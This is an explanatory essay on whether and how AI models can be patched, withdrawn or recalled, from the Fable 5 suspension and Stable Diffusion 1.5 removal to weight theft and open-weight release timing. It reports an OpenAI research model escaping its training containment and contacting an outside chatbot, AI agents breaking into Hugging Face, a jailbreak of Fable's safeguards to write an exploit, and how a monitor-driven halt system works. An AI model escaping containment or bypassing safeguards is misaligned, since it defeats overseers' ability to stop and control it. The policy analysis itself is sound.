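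| It can help design a pathogen or a cyberattack | Other people | Not if they want to use that ability |

The analogy to software patching holds well for insecure code and backdoors. If 95% of deployers install a correction, most of their customers are safer, and the remaining problem is the familiar one of reaching deployers who are slow to update. Open weights also have some advantages, since a deployer can add its own filter without waiting for the developer, or refuse an update that makes the model worse.

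A company that profits from keeping people in conversation might be slow to install a fix for flattery, since OpenAI's small test group seemed to like the flattering version. A chatbot's operator may also care less about harm to strangers than about complaints from customers. Liability laws could give both more reason to update, as they could for the owner of a neglected server.

The analogy to software patching fails for dangerous abilities. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL helps an attacker only when a victim runs the flawed version, so an attacker gains nothing by keeping an old copy. But a model that can plan a cyberattack is useful to an attacker wherever they run it, so an attacker with one old copy can still use that ability even if 95% of deployers install a version without it.

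The developer of a closed model has a better chance of stopping an attacker. If users get around a filter, the developer can change it, whereas someone with downloaded weights can keep trying against a copy the developer can't update. This advantage lasts only as long as the attacker has no open model good enough for the job.

Once a dangerous model is public, patching the systems it could be used to attack may be more useful than trying to patch the model. For example, if an old model can write attacks on the controllers that dose chlorine at water plants, the manufacturer can issue a fix for the controllers. Plants remain vulnerable until they install it, and software fixes often take months to spread. The human body can't be patched this way, so protection against pathogens has to come from other measures, such as the checks on DNA orders that Tse and colleagues recommend.

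## Can a dangerous AI model be recalled?

When nobody can remove a dangerous ability from the copies of a model in use, the remaining option is to stop people from using the model. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic do this with its two strongest models, three days after their release. Recalling published weights is much harder, because a developer can take down its download page but cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded.

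### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the department also threatened criminal charges.

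The order applied to foreign nationals, even those in the United States, but not to Americans abroad, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, the company disabled both models for everybody the same day. It kept its older models running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable as a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

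The department restored access in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos but kept the controls on everyone else and on Fable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

#### Was the model dangerous?

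The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The tests included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese open-weight family that American companies spend the most on. If these tests are right, the suspension kept very little from attackers, because they could get the same help from a model that nobody can switch off.

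Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and these then go to an older model.

The government could reply that it had to decide before anyone had done these tests, and that a mistaken suspension of a hosted model can be undone. In this case, customers lost access for less than three weeks. But the suspension followed months of conflict between the government and Anthropic. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon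 use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. That history gives outsiders a reason to wonder about the government's motive, though it does not show that officials acted in bad faith.

#### Did the government have the power?

American export rules cover sending technology abroad and releasing it to a foreigner on American soil. Giving someone access to Fable does neither in any obvious sense, because the user receives answers but never the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department's 2016 rule did not count potential access as a release, and that the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

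The department might answer that foreign laboratories can train a copy of a model on that model's answers. According to the essay, this is unconvincing because the rules do not treat sharing the version of a program that computers run as releasing its source code, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from that version.

A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised these objections, but Anthropic had obeyed without waiting for a court ruling. The company says it accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had to limit its own GPT-5.6 launch that month, also objected to case-by-case control.

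The suspension shows that a developer can stop a hosted model within hours, even one with a huge number of users. It is weaker evidence that a government can rely on a developer to do so, since a company willing to risk prosecution might have kept its model running while it fought the order.

#### Did customers move to open weights?

Some users probably switched to open models while Fable was suspended, but nobody has shown how many. Open models' share of Vercel's tokens jumped that summer, but the figures begin 12 days into the suspension, and all the data after the first week comes from after Fable's return. Other causes probably explain most of the rise.

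The security newsletter Resilient Cyber (2026) argues that the ban made open weights more attractive but warns against overstating the ban's role. It gives more weight to cost and to the quality of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out the same month at about a sixth of the price of comparable closed models. It also describes security researchers who were frustrated when the new filter moved their legitimate work to a weaker model.

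Most Fable customers could also switch to other closed models, such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The ban may have mattered more to governments and large companies planning for the next decade, because they had seen a supplier's strongest model disappear on a Friday evening.

### When users want a model back

Users can make a developer reverse a withdrawal. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many people had built routines around the old model, and some said they felt they had lost a friend. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

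In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o and went back to an earlier version, without much protest. In August it removed the whole model. OpenAI was replacing a product and had not declared an emergency, so it could restore the model when users protested. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after giving notice, when about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

A company would find it harder to give in to users who want to keep a model if it had announced that the model was dangerous. But evidence of harm is often disputed, as it was with Fable, and a company that earns money from attached users has a reason to side with them when the evidence is doubtful. The users most attached to a flattering chatbot may also be the ones it harms most.

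### How fast can a developer stop its own model?

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model found a gap in the barriers around its training environment and contacted a chatbot on the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

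In November OpenAI described a central halt system for research, in OpenAI's *Control Room*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training and flags a problem.
2. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
3. The next time the job asks for the model's output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

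The process takes up to 35 seconds after the order to stop, because the software keeps a temporary record of earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again.

If this system had worked as described in September, and the person who saw the alert had ordered a stop at once, the run would have ended less than 20 minutes after the escape instead of nearly three hours after it. Almost all of those minutes would have been spent noticing the problem. Noticing the Medicare breach took weeks, so 35 seconds would have made no difference there.

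Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to others. ChatGPT and other public services have separate shutdown procedures. Neither arrangement can undo what a model has already done on somebody else's computer or stop a copy running outside OpenAI's systems.

### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway, a New York company, published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022 with funding from Stability AI. Stability AI almost immediately asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property, then withdrew the request, according to a thread in Hugging Face's *Report: Legal issue(s)*.

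A more serious complaint followed in December 2023, when researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. The model's training data came from this collection of more than five billion captioned images. People were also using the model to make such images. One of the researchers, David Thiel, told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering versions of the model, especially those without safeguards.

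Runway removed the model from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, eight months later, according to The Star's *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024). Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code" and did not mention abuse.

Other people re-uploaded the same files. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers what it calls an archival copy, identical to Runway's original. In July 2025 a user called aki0327 mistook an error on Runway's page for a licence problem and asked for access on Hugging Face's forum. Another user replied that the page had been deleted and named one with the same content. The page for flishh's copy describes it as a mirror of the old page and lists programs that run the model on a personal computer. According to a page on Hugging Face, a developer converted one of the re-uploaded copies in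 2026 to work with different software.

There is no reliable count of downloads since the removal. Hugging Face does not track downloads of Comfy-Org's copy. In spring 2025 it showed 33,004 downloads in a month for another page, called sd15, whose name suggests that it holds the same model, but the page has no description to confirm this. Most downloads used to go through one page with one counter, so the removal made the model's spread harder to measure.

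Runway's decision broke programs that fetched the model from its old address, and newcomers had to look for another copy. The user aki0327 found one through a single forum post.

However, this was a weak test of what a hosting site could do, because only the publisher withdrew the model and Hugging Face kept hosting the copies. Several copies have the model's full name in their titles, so Hugging Face could have found those in minutes if it had tried to remove them.

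### What can governments still restrict?

The summary of *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) states, "Once model weights are published, developers lose control." It adds that export controls can still work at the right choke points, which are places many users have to pass through, such as a popular hosting site.

| Where to act | What a government could require | Who could still use the model |
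|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites | Remove the model and block exact copies | People who have a copy, or find an altered one or a foreign site |
| Firms that run models for customers | Stop offering it | People who run it themselves or use a foreign firm |
| Firms that rent out machines | Check customers and forbid the model | People who own a suitable machine or hide what they run |
| Sellers of AI chips | Refuse some buyers | People who already have enough chips |
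| Businesses | Stop using it in products | Private users and criminals |

Hosting sites can find exact copies automatically by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes completely if anyone alters the file even slightly. This method therefore misses altered copies. Comfy-Org's page, for example, offers one file with the same hash as Runway's original and another that stores the same weights in a more compact form. A block based on Runway's hash would miss the second file, even though it makes nearly the same pictures. To catch it, the site would have to compare the weights themselves or test what each suspicious model does.

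Firms that run models for customers are probably best placed to cut off access to a dangerous open model. There are few large ones, they know which model each customer has requested, and they can end access as quickly as a closed developer can. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which argues against broad limits on open models, agrees that firms providing access are often best placed to act on misuse. Firms that only rent out machines know much less about which models their customers run, because customers install their own software and expect the firm not to look at it.

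A ban on commercial use would have little effect on criminals, but banks, hospitals and software companies would mostly obey it. The ban would therefore be useful if the danger were a flaw in the model itself, such as a hidden backdoor or a tendency to write insecure code, but it would do little about a model that helps people plan attacks.

American export law may be a poor tool for recalling a dangerous model. A Harvard Law Review essay notes that the rules exempt software already in wide circulation. The essay discusses the exemption as a possible defence for Anthropic, but the exemption seems to fit published weights at least as well.

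Lawfare describes a push to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes the US Treasury Secretary saying sanctions are "on the table". But any broad restrictions would meet strong opposition. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have signed a letter opposing them. Many American companies now depend on Chinese open models, so a sudden ban would interrupt a lot of ordinary work, much as the Fable suspension did.

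### How much does the hardware matter?

The copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ybelkada's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page takes up 5.48 gigabytes. It fits on a cheap memory stick and runs on a laptop, so no cloud firm or chip seller could stop anyone from using it.

GLM-5.2 has about 744 billion weights. It is cheap to store, because even the full version fits on one large hard disk, but running it at a useful speed takes expensive chips. An Nvidia H200, a common choice, has 141 gigabytes of memory. The next table shows how many H200s it takes just to hold the weights.

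| Precision of the weights | Size of GLM-5.2 | H200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1,488 GB | 11 |
| 8 bits | 744 GB | 6 |
| 4 bits | 372 GB | 3 |

In practice a user also needs some extra memory for the text the model is working on. Few individuals own machines with enough memory, so most users of a model this size run it through a cloud firm. Restrictions on cloud firms would therefore reach a far larger share of GLM-5.2's users than of Stable Diffusion's.

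But compression cuts the number of chips from eleven to three, usually with some loss of quality. GLM-5.2 also uses only about 40 billion of its weights for each token, so a user can run the 4-bit version slowly from the ordinary memory of a large workstation. One slow copy is enough for someone to ask a few dangerous questions. An attack that needs thousands of agents at once takes a data centre or a lot of rented computing time, which a cloud firm is more likely to notice. Control over large computers is therefore better at limiting the scale of misuse than at preventing it.

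The advantage also shrinks as small models improve. Resilient Cyber reports that the security company AISLE tested small open-weight models on some of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to demonstrate an earlier Mythos model. All eight models detected the best-known one, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Detecting a flaw that someone else has already found is easier than discovering it, so the test doesn't show that these models match Mythos. But it suggests that governments shouldn't assume dangerous cyber abilities will stay limited to models too large to run at home.

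### What could a European recall order do?

The European Commission has had an explicit legal power to recall AI models since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, summarised in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission can test a model and order its provider, usually the developer, to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

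The Commission would usually hold a structured dialogue with the provider before issuing an order, so an order would normally come less suddenly than the letter to Anthropic did. In the dialogue, the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This gives companies a chance to correct mistakes about the evidence, but it would be slow in an emergency.

On 11 September 2026 a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen writes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised recall in connection with specific incidents, but he still considers a recall unlikely.

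The Act distinguishes withdrawal, which stops a system from reaching new users, from recall, which also aims to end its use by those who already have it. It defines both terms for AI systems but not for the models inside them, though the same meanings presumably apply to models. A closed developer could carry out either order by blocking European customers. Companies already restrict services by country, so this should be easier than sorting users by nationality, and a European order need not cause a worldwide shutdown. Some users would get around the block by disguising their location.

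The developer of an open-weight model can only partly withdraw it, by taking down its own pages and no longer running the model for Europeans. To recall it, the developer could publish a warning and write to the deployers it knows about, but it has no list of everyone who downloaded the file and cannot disable their copies. The legal definition of recall covers measures "aiming to achieve" an end to use, so a developer might comply fully while thousands of copies kept running.

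The order could still do some good, since cloud firms and large companies in Europe would probably stop using a model that the Commission had publicly called too dangerous, if only for fear of lawsuits. But the Commission's powers here apply to the model's provider, and it is less clear whom it would order to act against a copy uploaded by a volunteer or a derivative made by someone anonymous. A foreign developer with no business in Europe might also ignore a fine.

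### What if someone steals the weights?

All the advantages of recalling a closed model depend on the developer having the only copies. If a thief had taken Fable's weights before 12 June, the government's order would have cut off Anthropic's customers and left the thief's copy running.

Developers have lost control of model weights before. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the files on a public forum, and copies spread despite Meta's takedown requests. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. The French company Mistral confirmed that it was a compressed version of one of its models, leaked by an employee of an early customer. The employee could leak it without hacking Mistral's servers because Mistral had given the customer a copy.

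In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing employees to breaking into the building. They concluded that protecting weights from the most capable states would take much more investment over several years.

The size of a model's weights helps the defender a little. If the weights take up a terabyte and the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them to 100 megabits per second, copying them over the network takes about 22 hours. A working monitoring system could detect the theft in that time. The limit would not stop an insider who copied the weights directly to a hard disk.

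A thief may at first hold the only stolen copy of a model, which police could in principle seize, whereas a popular open model has thousands of holders from the first day. But a foreign intelligence service would not give its copy back, and a thief who fears arrest can publish the files. The developer may not know about the theft, in which case it would have no reason to warn anyone. Outside researchers working on defenses would not have the weights, so they could not study the model as they can an open one.

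Distillation creates a milder version of the same problem. Someone who trains another model on Claude's answers gets only part of Claude's ability, but Anthropic cannot switch that model off. Closed developers who want to keep the power to recall a model therefore have to guard both its weights and its answers. Every new hosting partner with a copy of the weights gives thieves another place to steal them.

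## Does it matter whether closed or open release comes first?

A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights it has published. Starting closed therefore keeps both choices available, which seems a good reason to offer every powerful model as a service first. The strength of that reason depends on what people learn while the model stays closed, and on who gets a similar model elsewhere during that time.

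### What is waiting worth?

Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later "option value". In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it for wild land that someone could build on now or later but could never restore afterwards.

Suppose a new model will matter for five years, until better ones replace it. If it is harmless, publishing the weights gives society 10 more units of value a year than offering the model as a service. If it has a dangerous ability that nobody has found yet, publishing them does 40 units of harm a year. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it has such an ability.

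Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being harmless, in which case publishing it adds 10 units of value a year, and a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it does 40 units of harm a year. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 a year, or 25 over five years. If a year of hosted use and testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, the developer could wait and publish it only if it is harmless. Publishing for the remaining four years would then have an expected value of 0.9 × 10 × 4 = 36.

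| Choice | Expected value over five years |
|---|---|
| Never publish | 0 |
| Publish now | 25 |
| Test for a year, then publish if harmless | 36 |
| Publish now and recall after a year if dangerous | 41 |

Publishing now would do good on average, but waiting beats it by 11 because published weights can't be recalled. If they could be, as in the last row, the developer would gain 5 in the first year and the same 36 afterwards, so it would have no reason to wait.

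The testing also has to be good enough. If it catches only a share *s* of dangerous models, waiting is worth 20 + 16*s*, which exceeds 25 only when *s* is above about 31%. Testers of a model that will become open have a harder job than testers of a hosted one, because users can retrain it. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model adversarially to see how dangerous it could become, according to Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

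### What does waiting cost?

The example assumes that the developer opens a harmless model after a year. A company that sells subscriptions to a closed model has a reason to delay. If the chance that it opens the model as promised is *r*, waiting is worth 36*r*, and publishing now is better whenever *r* is below about 69%.

There are few cases to judge *r* by. OpenAI released the full GPT-2, 264 days after announcing it, but did not release another open large language model until gpt-oss.

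AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that developers had begun to treat lagging models as the only ones safe to open. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the company's closed models. If everyone follows that rule, people who need the best model will always have to rent it, and they won't be able to inspect it or keep their data from its developer. Cautious laws can have the same effect. If a developer is liable for what strangers do with its model, it can limit the danger by hosting the model, but not if it publishes the weights.

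The essay argues for restricting open models only on confident evidence of harm, and in August 2025 it reported little such evidence. That part of the argument has held up poorly, because AI agents have since broken into Hugging Face and researchers have used AI to turn an old PHP flaw into a working attack. But the essay also accepts independent testing before release, which is much of what a cautious regulator would want from the waiting period.

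Delaying open release may also leave fewer organisations able to offer an alternative. Three providers account for about 88% of the AI that American companies use in production through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote the article, works for the AI company Reflection and argues for open weights.

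A developer's own preference is a poor guide to when it should publish a model. Commey points out that a company that profits from limiting access may limit it more than is good for society, but one that publishes a model to undercut a rival may do so too early, because the harm from misuse falls on other people. A binding release date that only a failed safety test could postpone would be one way to keep the benefit of waiting without relying on the company's goodwill.

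### Who gains from an early release?

Commey's model is based on the observation that withholding weights delays some groups more than others. A foreign intelligence service may steal the weights, train a copy on the model's answers or buy access through a middleman. Volunteers who maintain free software usually can't or won't do any of these things. Withholding a model may therefore delay defenders longer than the attackers it is aimed at.

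Commey's model has three groups: sophisticated attackers, defenders spread across many organisations, and opportunists, who would misuse an AI model only if it were easy to get. While the AI model is closed, each group might find an adequate substitute. If a group does so at a constant rate of *λ* per year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). In the baseline, *λ* is 0.70 for defenders (an average wait of 1.43 years) and 0.95 for sophisticated attackers (1.05 years).

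Publishing the weights gives everybody the model at once. At a given date, it therefore adds something only for those who would still have been without a substitute:

*added capability* = *q* × e^(−*λt*),

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. After one year:

| Group | Chance of having no substitute | Added if *q* = 1 for all | Added at Commey's baseline *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 50% | 0.50 | 0.47 |
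| Sophisticated attackers | 39% | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Opportunists | Nearly 100% | Nearly 1 | – |

If a released model is equally useful to both groups, release helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers, because more of the attackers would have found a substitute anyway. The baseline assumes the model is somewhat more useful to attackers (1.10) than to defenders (0.95), which nearly closes this gap. At these baseline values, attackers gain the most within the first seven months.

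Opportunists gain far more than defenders or sophisticated attackers. If a unit of capability does as much harm in a sophisticated attacker's hands as it prevents in a defender's, release does 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11 more good than harm, leaving opportunists aside. Opportunists would cancel that gain unless a unit of capability did less than about a ninth as much harm in their hands as in a sophisticated attacker's. That is possible, since many of them have little skill, but a capable model supplies some of the skill they lack.

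Commey chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

#### Can defenders get a head start?

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders first and publish the weights later. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos resembles the first step of this plan. The head start helps only if defenders have protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public.

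Suppose defenders finish at a rate of *μ* per year, attackers find a substitute at rate *λ*, and the developer publishes after *τ* years. The chance that the defenders finish in a short interval d*t* around time *t* is *μ*e^(−*μt*) d*t*. The chance that attackers still have nothing at that time is e^(−*λt*). Multiplying the two and adding up every moment until publication gives

*P* = ∫₀^τ *μ*e^(−(*μ*+*λ*)*t*) d*t* = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ*+*λ*)*τ*)).

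The first factor is the chance that defenders would win the race if there were no deadline. The second is the chance that somebody wins before the deadline.

In the baseline *μ* is 2.5, so defenders take nearly five months on average. With *λ* = 0.95 and a one-year window, the chance of success is 0.725 × 0.968, or about 70%. Z.ai waited two weeks between announcing GLM-5.3 and publishing its weights. At the same rates, a two-week window has only a 9% chance of success. Extending the window also helps little when defenders are much slower than attackers. If defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, the chance of success is 11% with a one-year window and barely higher with an endless one.

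Commey concludes that a developer should tie the window to results, such as tested patches and the number of systems protected, rather than to the calendar. The formula also describes a single deployment, but in practice there are thousands of defenders, and a window long enough for the big web hosts may be too short for a small town's water company.

#### Why each kind of release can win

The full model adds the everyday benefits of each kind of release, the harm from opportunists, and a one-off penalty for weights that nobody can recall once they are released. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

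| Policy | When it tends to do best | Share of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Closed or gated access | Opportunists would do great harm, and attackers are slow to find substitutes | 18% |
| Defenders first, open weights later | Misuse is costly, but wide access is valuable in the end | 31% |
| Open weights with safeguards | Misuse is moderate, and many independent defenders add real protection | 44% |
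| Open weights with few restrictions | Misuse is so rare that safeguards mainly obstruct honest users | 7% |

Safeguards help even though a skilled attacker can remove them, because many opportunists won't bother to. The baseline assumption is that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' benefit by 13%.

The case for closed access weakens as attackers get faster at finding substitutes. If a hostile government already has an equivalent model, keeping another one closed doesn't limit that government and may deprive defenders of a tool. Closed access would still prevent harm from opportunists and avoid any lasting damage from copies that nobody can recall.

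The percentages count combinations of assumptions that Commey chose, not the odds that a policy is right. A wider range of assumptions raises the share of combinations in which closed access wins from 18% to 32%, and a narrower range lowers it to 8%. Closed access wins in 2.5% of the combinations where opportunistic misuse is in its lowest quarter and 38% of those where it is in its highest.

All these results assume that each group finds its substitute independently and that opportunists hardly ever find one. This is a weakness, because in practice the most likely substitute is another company's open model, which becomes available to everyone on the same day. If someone else is sure to publish an equivalent within six months, then after a year it makes no difference to any of the three groups whether this developer published first.

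### What if somebody else publishes a similar model?

Commey's model formalises part of an argument that Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors made in 2024. They proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, closed models and other tools. An analyst starts with a specific threat, asks how serious it already is and how well existing defences cope, and only then looks at what the open model adds. Kapoor and his co-authors found too little evidence in the research available at the time to say how large the marginal risk was.

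Judging a release by the risk it adds beyond existing open models is sensible for a single release, but it can miss the combined effect of many. Suppose ten developers in turn each openly release a model 5% more dangerous than the strongest open one so far. Each release adds little, but together they raise the danger by 63%. The first developer to openly release a model at a new level of capability also adds much more risk than those who follow a month later, so the order of release matters most at the frontier.

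Overseers can therefore estimate how long they have to prepare by measuring how far open models trail closed ones. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the gap on hacking tasks, most recently in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 on an index of cyber skills from the research group Epoch AI. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses general benchmark scores.

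| What was compared | Period | How far behind | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading open models, hacking tasks | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months | AISI |
| Leading open models, hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general benchmarks | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon's Ergo, general benchmarks | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

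The figures are consistent, since a model can be closer to the frontier in general work than in hacking. AISI also found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. That is a delay of about five months, and AISI believes the gap has broadly held since July.

All of these comparisons use closed models that developers had released. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased research model, so the gap between open models and the best models inside the laboratories is larger.

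A gap of this size may not give defenders enough time. At Commey's baseline rate, they would finish a given protection within six and a half months 74% of the time, but within 93 days only 47% of the time. The record of ordinary software is less encouraging, since half of the Java projects that updated after public notice of a flaw took more than 88 days to do so.

The gap also depends on closed release itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in July a White House official accused Moonshot of using distillation to build Kimi K3. If Amodei is right, offering a model as a service eventually leads to a similar open model. A developer that wanted more time would have to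 restrict hosted access as well, and so give up some of the benefits of releasing the model.

### Can a society change course?

Old open models matter less as better ones appear. By 2030, a criminal using GLM-5.3 will mostly face software that defenders have checked with far stronger models, though systems that nobody updates will still be exposed.

The biological risk from a model may not fall much as the model ages. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while preparing a defence would take years even if all went well. A model that could give such help would remain dangerous long after people had stopped using it for anything else.

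The things people build around models can also outlast the models. Energy researchers call a similar problem carbon lock-in. In 2000 Gregory Unruh argued that fossil fuels stayed dominant partly because technologies and institutions had grown up together. Power stations and roads created companies, professions, regulators and habits, which in turn favoured more power stations and roads. A cheaper or cleaner alternative then had to compete with the whole system.

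The equipment alone can commit a society for decades. Steven Davis, Ken Caldeira and Damon Matthews estimated in 2010 that existing power stations, vehicles and other fuel-burning equipment would emit about 496 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2060 if people used them for their normal lifespan.

AI has less of this physical lock-in. The same data centre can run open or closed models, and Vercel's customers abandon a typical model within months. But a company with a large open-model business has engineers who know how to run those models, and its contracts may promise that no data will leave the building. A company that buys a closed service may never have hired such engineers.

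Laws could be harder to change. If legislators write safety rules while nearly all powerful models are closed, they may assume that a developer can watch its users and switch the model off. An open-weight developer could not comply with such rules even if its model were harmless. If they write the rules when thousands of businesses depend on open weights, those businesses will lobby against any duty that only a company hosting the model could fulfil. In either case, the law then protects the market that existed when it was written.

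Institutional lock-in can still be overcome. Coal generated about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012, and the country closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. Cheaper alternatives, a carbon price and pollution rules contributed. But closing the stations did not remove the carbon dioxide they had already emitted, just as a move to closed models would leave the old open ones in circulation. Most of those models would matter less every year, though, whereas carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries.

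#### When a whole country depends on a supplier

Lawfare compares China's open models with the subsidised telephone equipment that Chinese companies supplied to poorer countries twenty years ago. Ethiopia came to depend on its network, and it took years and a second supplier, also Chinese, to regain some bargaining power. Free model weights could have a similar effect, because a country that adopts them also needs chips, software and expertise, and may get these from China too.

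*Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes the worldwide adoption of Chinese open models as self-reinforcing. *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, by the European think tank CFG, warns that Europeans who adopt these models uncritically may replace one dependence with another.

The comparison with telephones is limited because a network's supplier has to keep maintaining it, whereas a country that holds a model's weights can keep running them after a quarrel with the developer. Fable's users had no such protection in June. A holder of Chinese weights still depends on the developer for the next version, and at the current pace an AI system without updates falls behind quickly.

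### The 2026 dispute over limits on open weights

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the best American models, and officials in Washington began to discuss restrictions. Axios describes the shock in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, companies opposed to restrictions published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land counted 77 initial signatories in *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*.

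Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic the only leading American laboratory that had not signed (Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026)). OpenAI's signature was somewhat surprising because, two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that it and Anthropic both favoured closer scrutiny. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said that such scrutiny could let the largest companies use safety rules to shut out competitors.

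The letter concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that more people can find flaws in a model that is open to inspection, and that relying on a few closed providers would create single points of failure. It asks for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for shared datasets and testing tools.

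Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban. He wrote that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little about misuse, because attackers are rarely legitimate American businesses. He proposed three measures instead:

- Keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.
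- Act against distillation on an industrial scale.
- Require safety tests before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

According to SiliconANGLE, Nvidia and Anthropic both oppose a blanket ban and want regulators to focus on specific risks. Both have money at stake. Nvidia gains when thousands of organisations buy chips to run their own models, and Amodei's first proposal would cost it sales. Anthropic competes with the open models it wants tested, though it would have to submit its own models for testing too.

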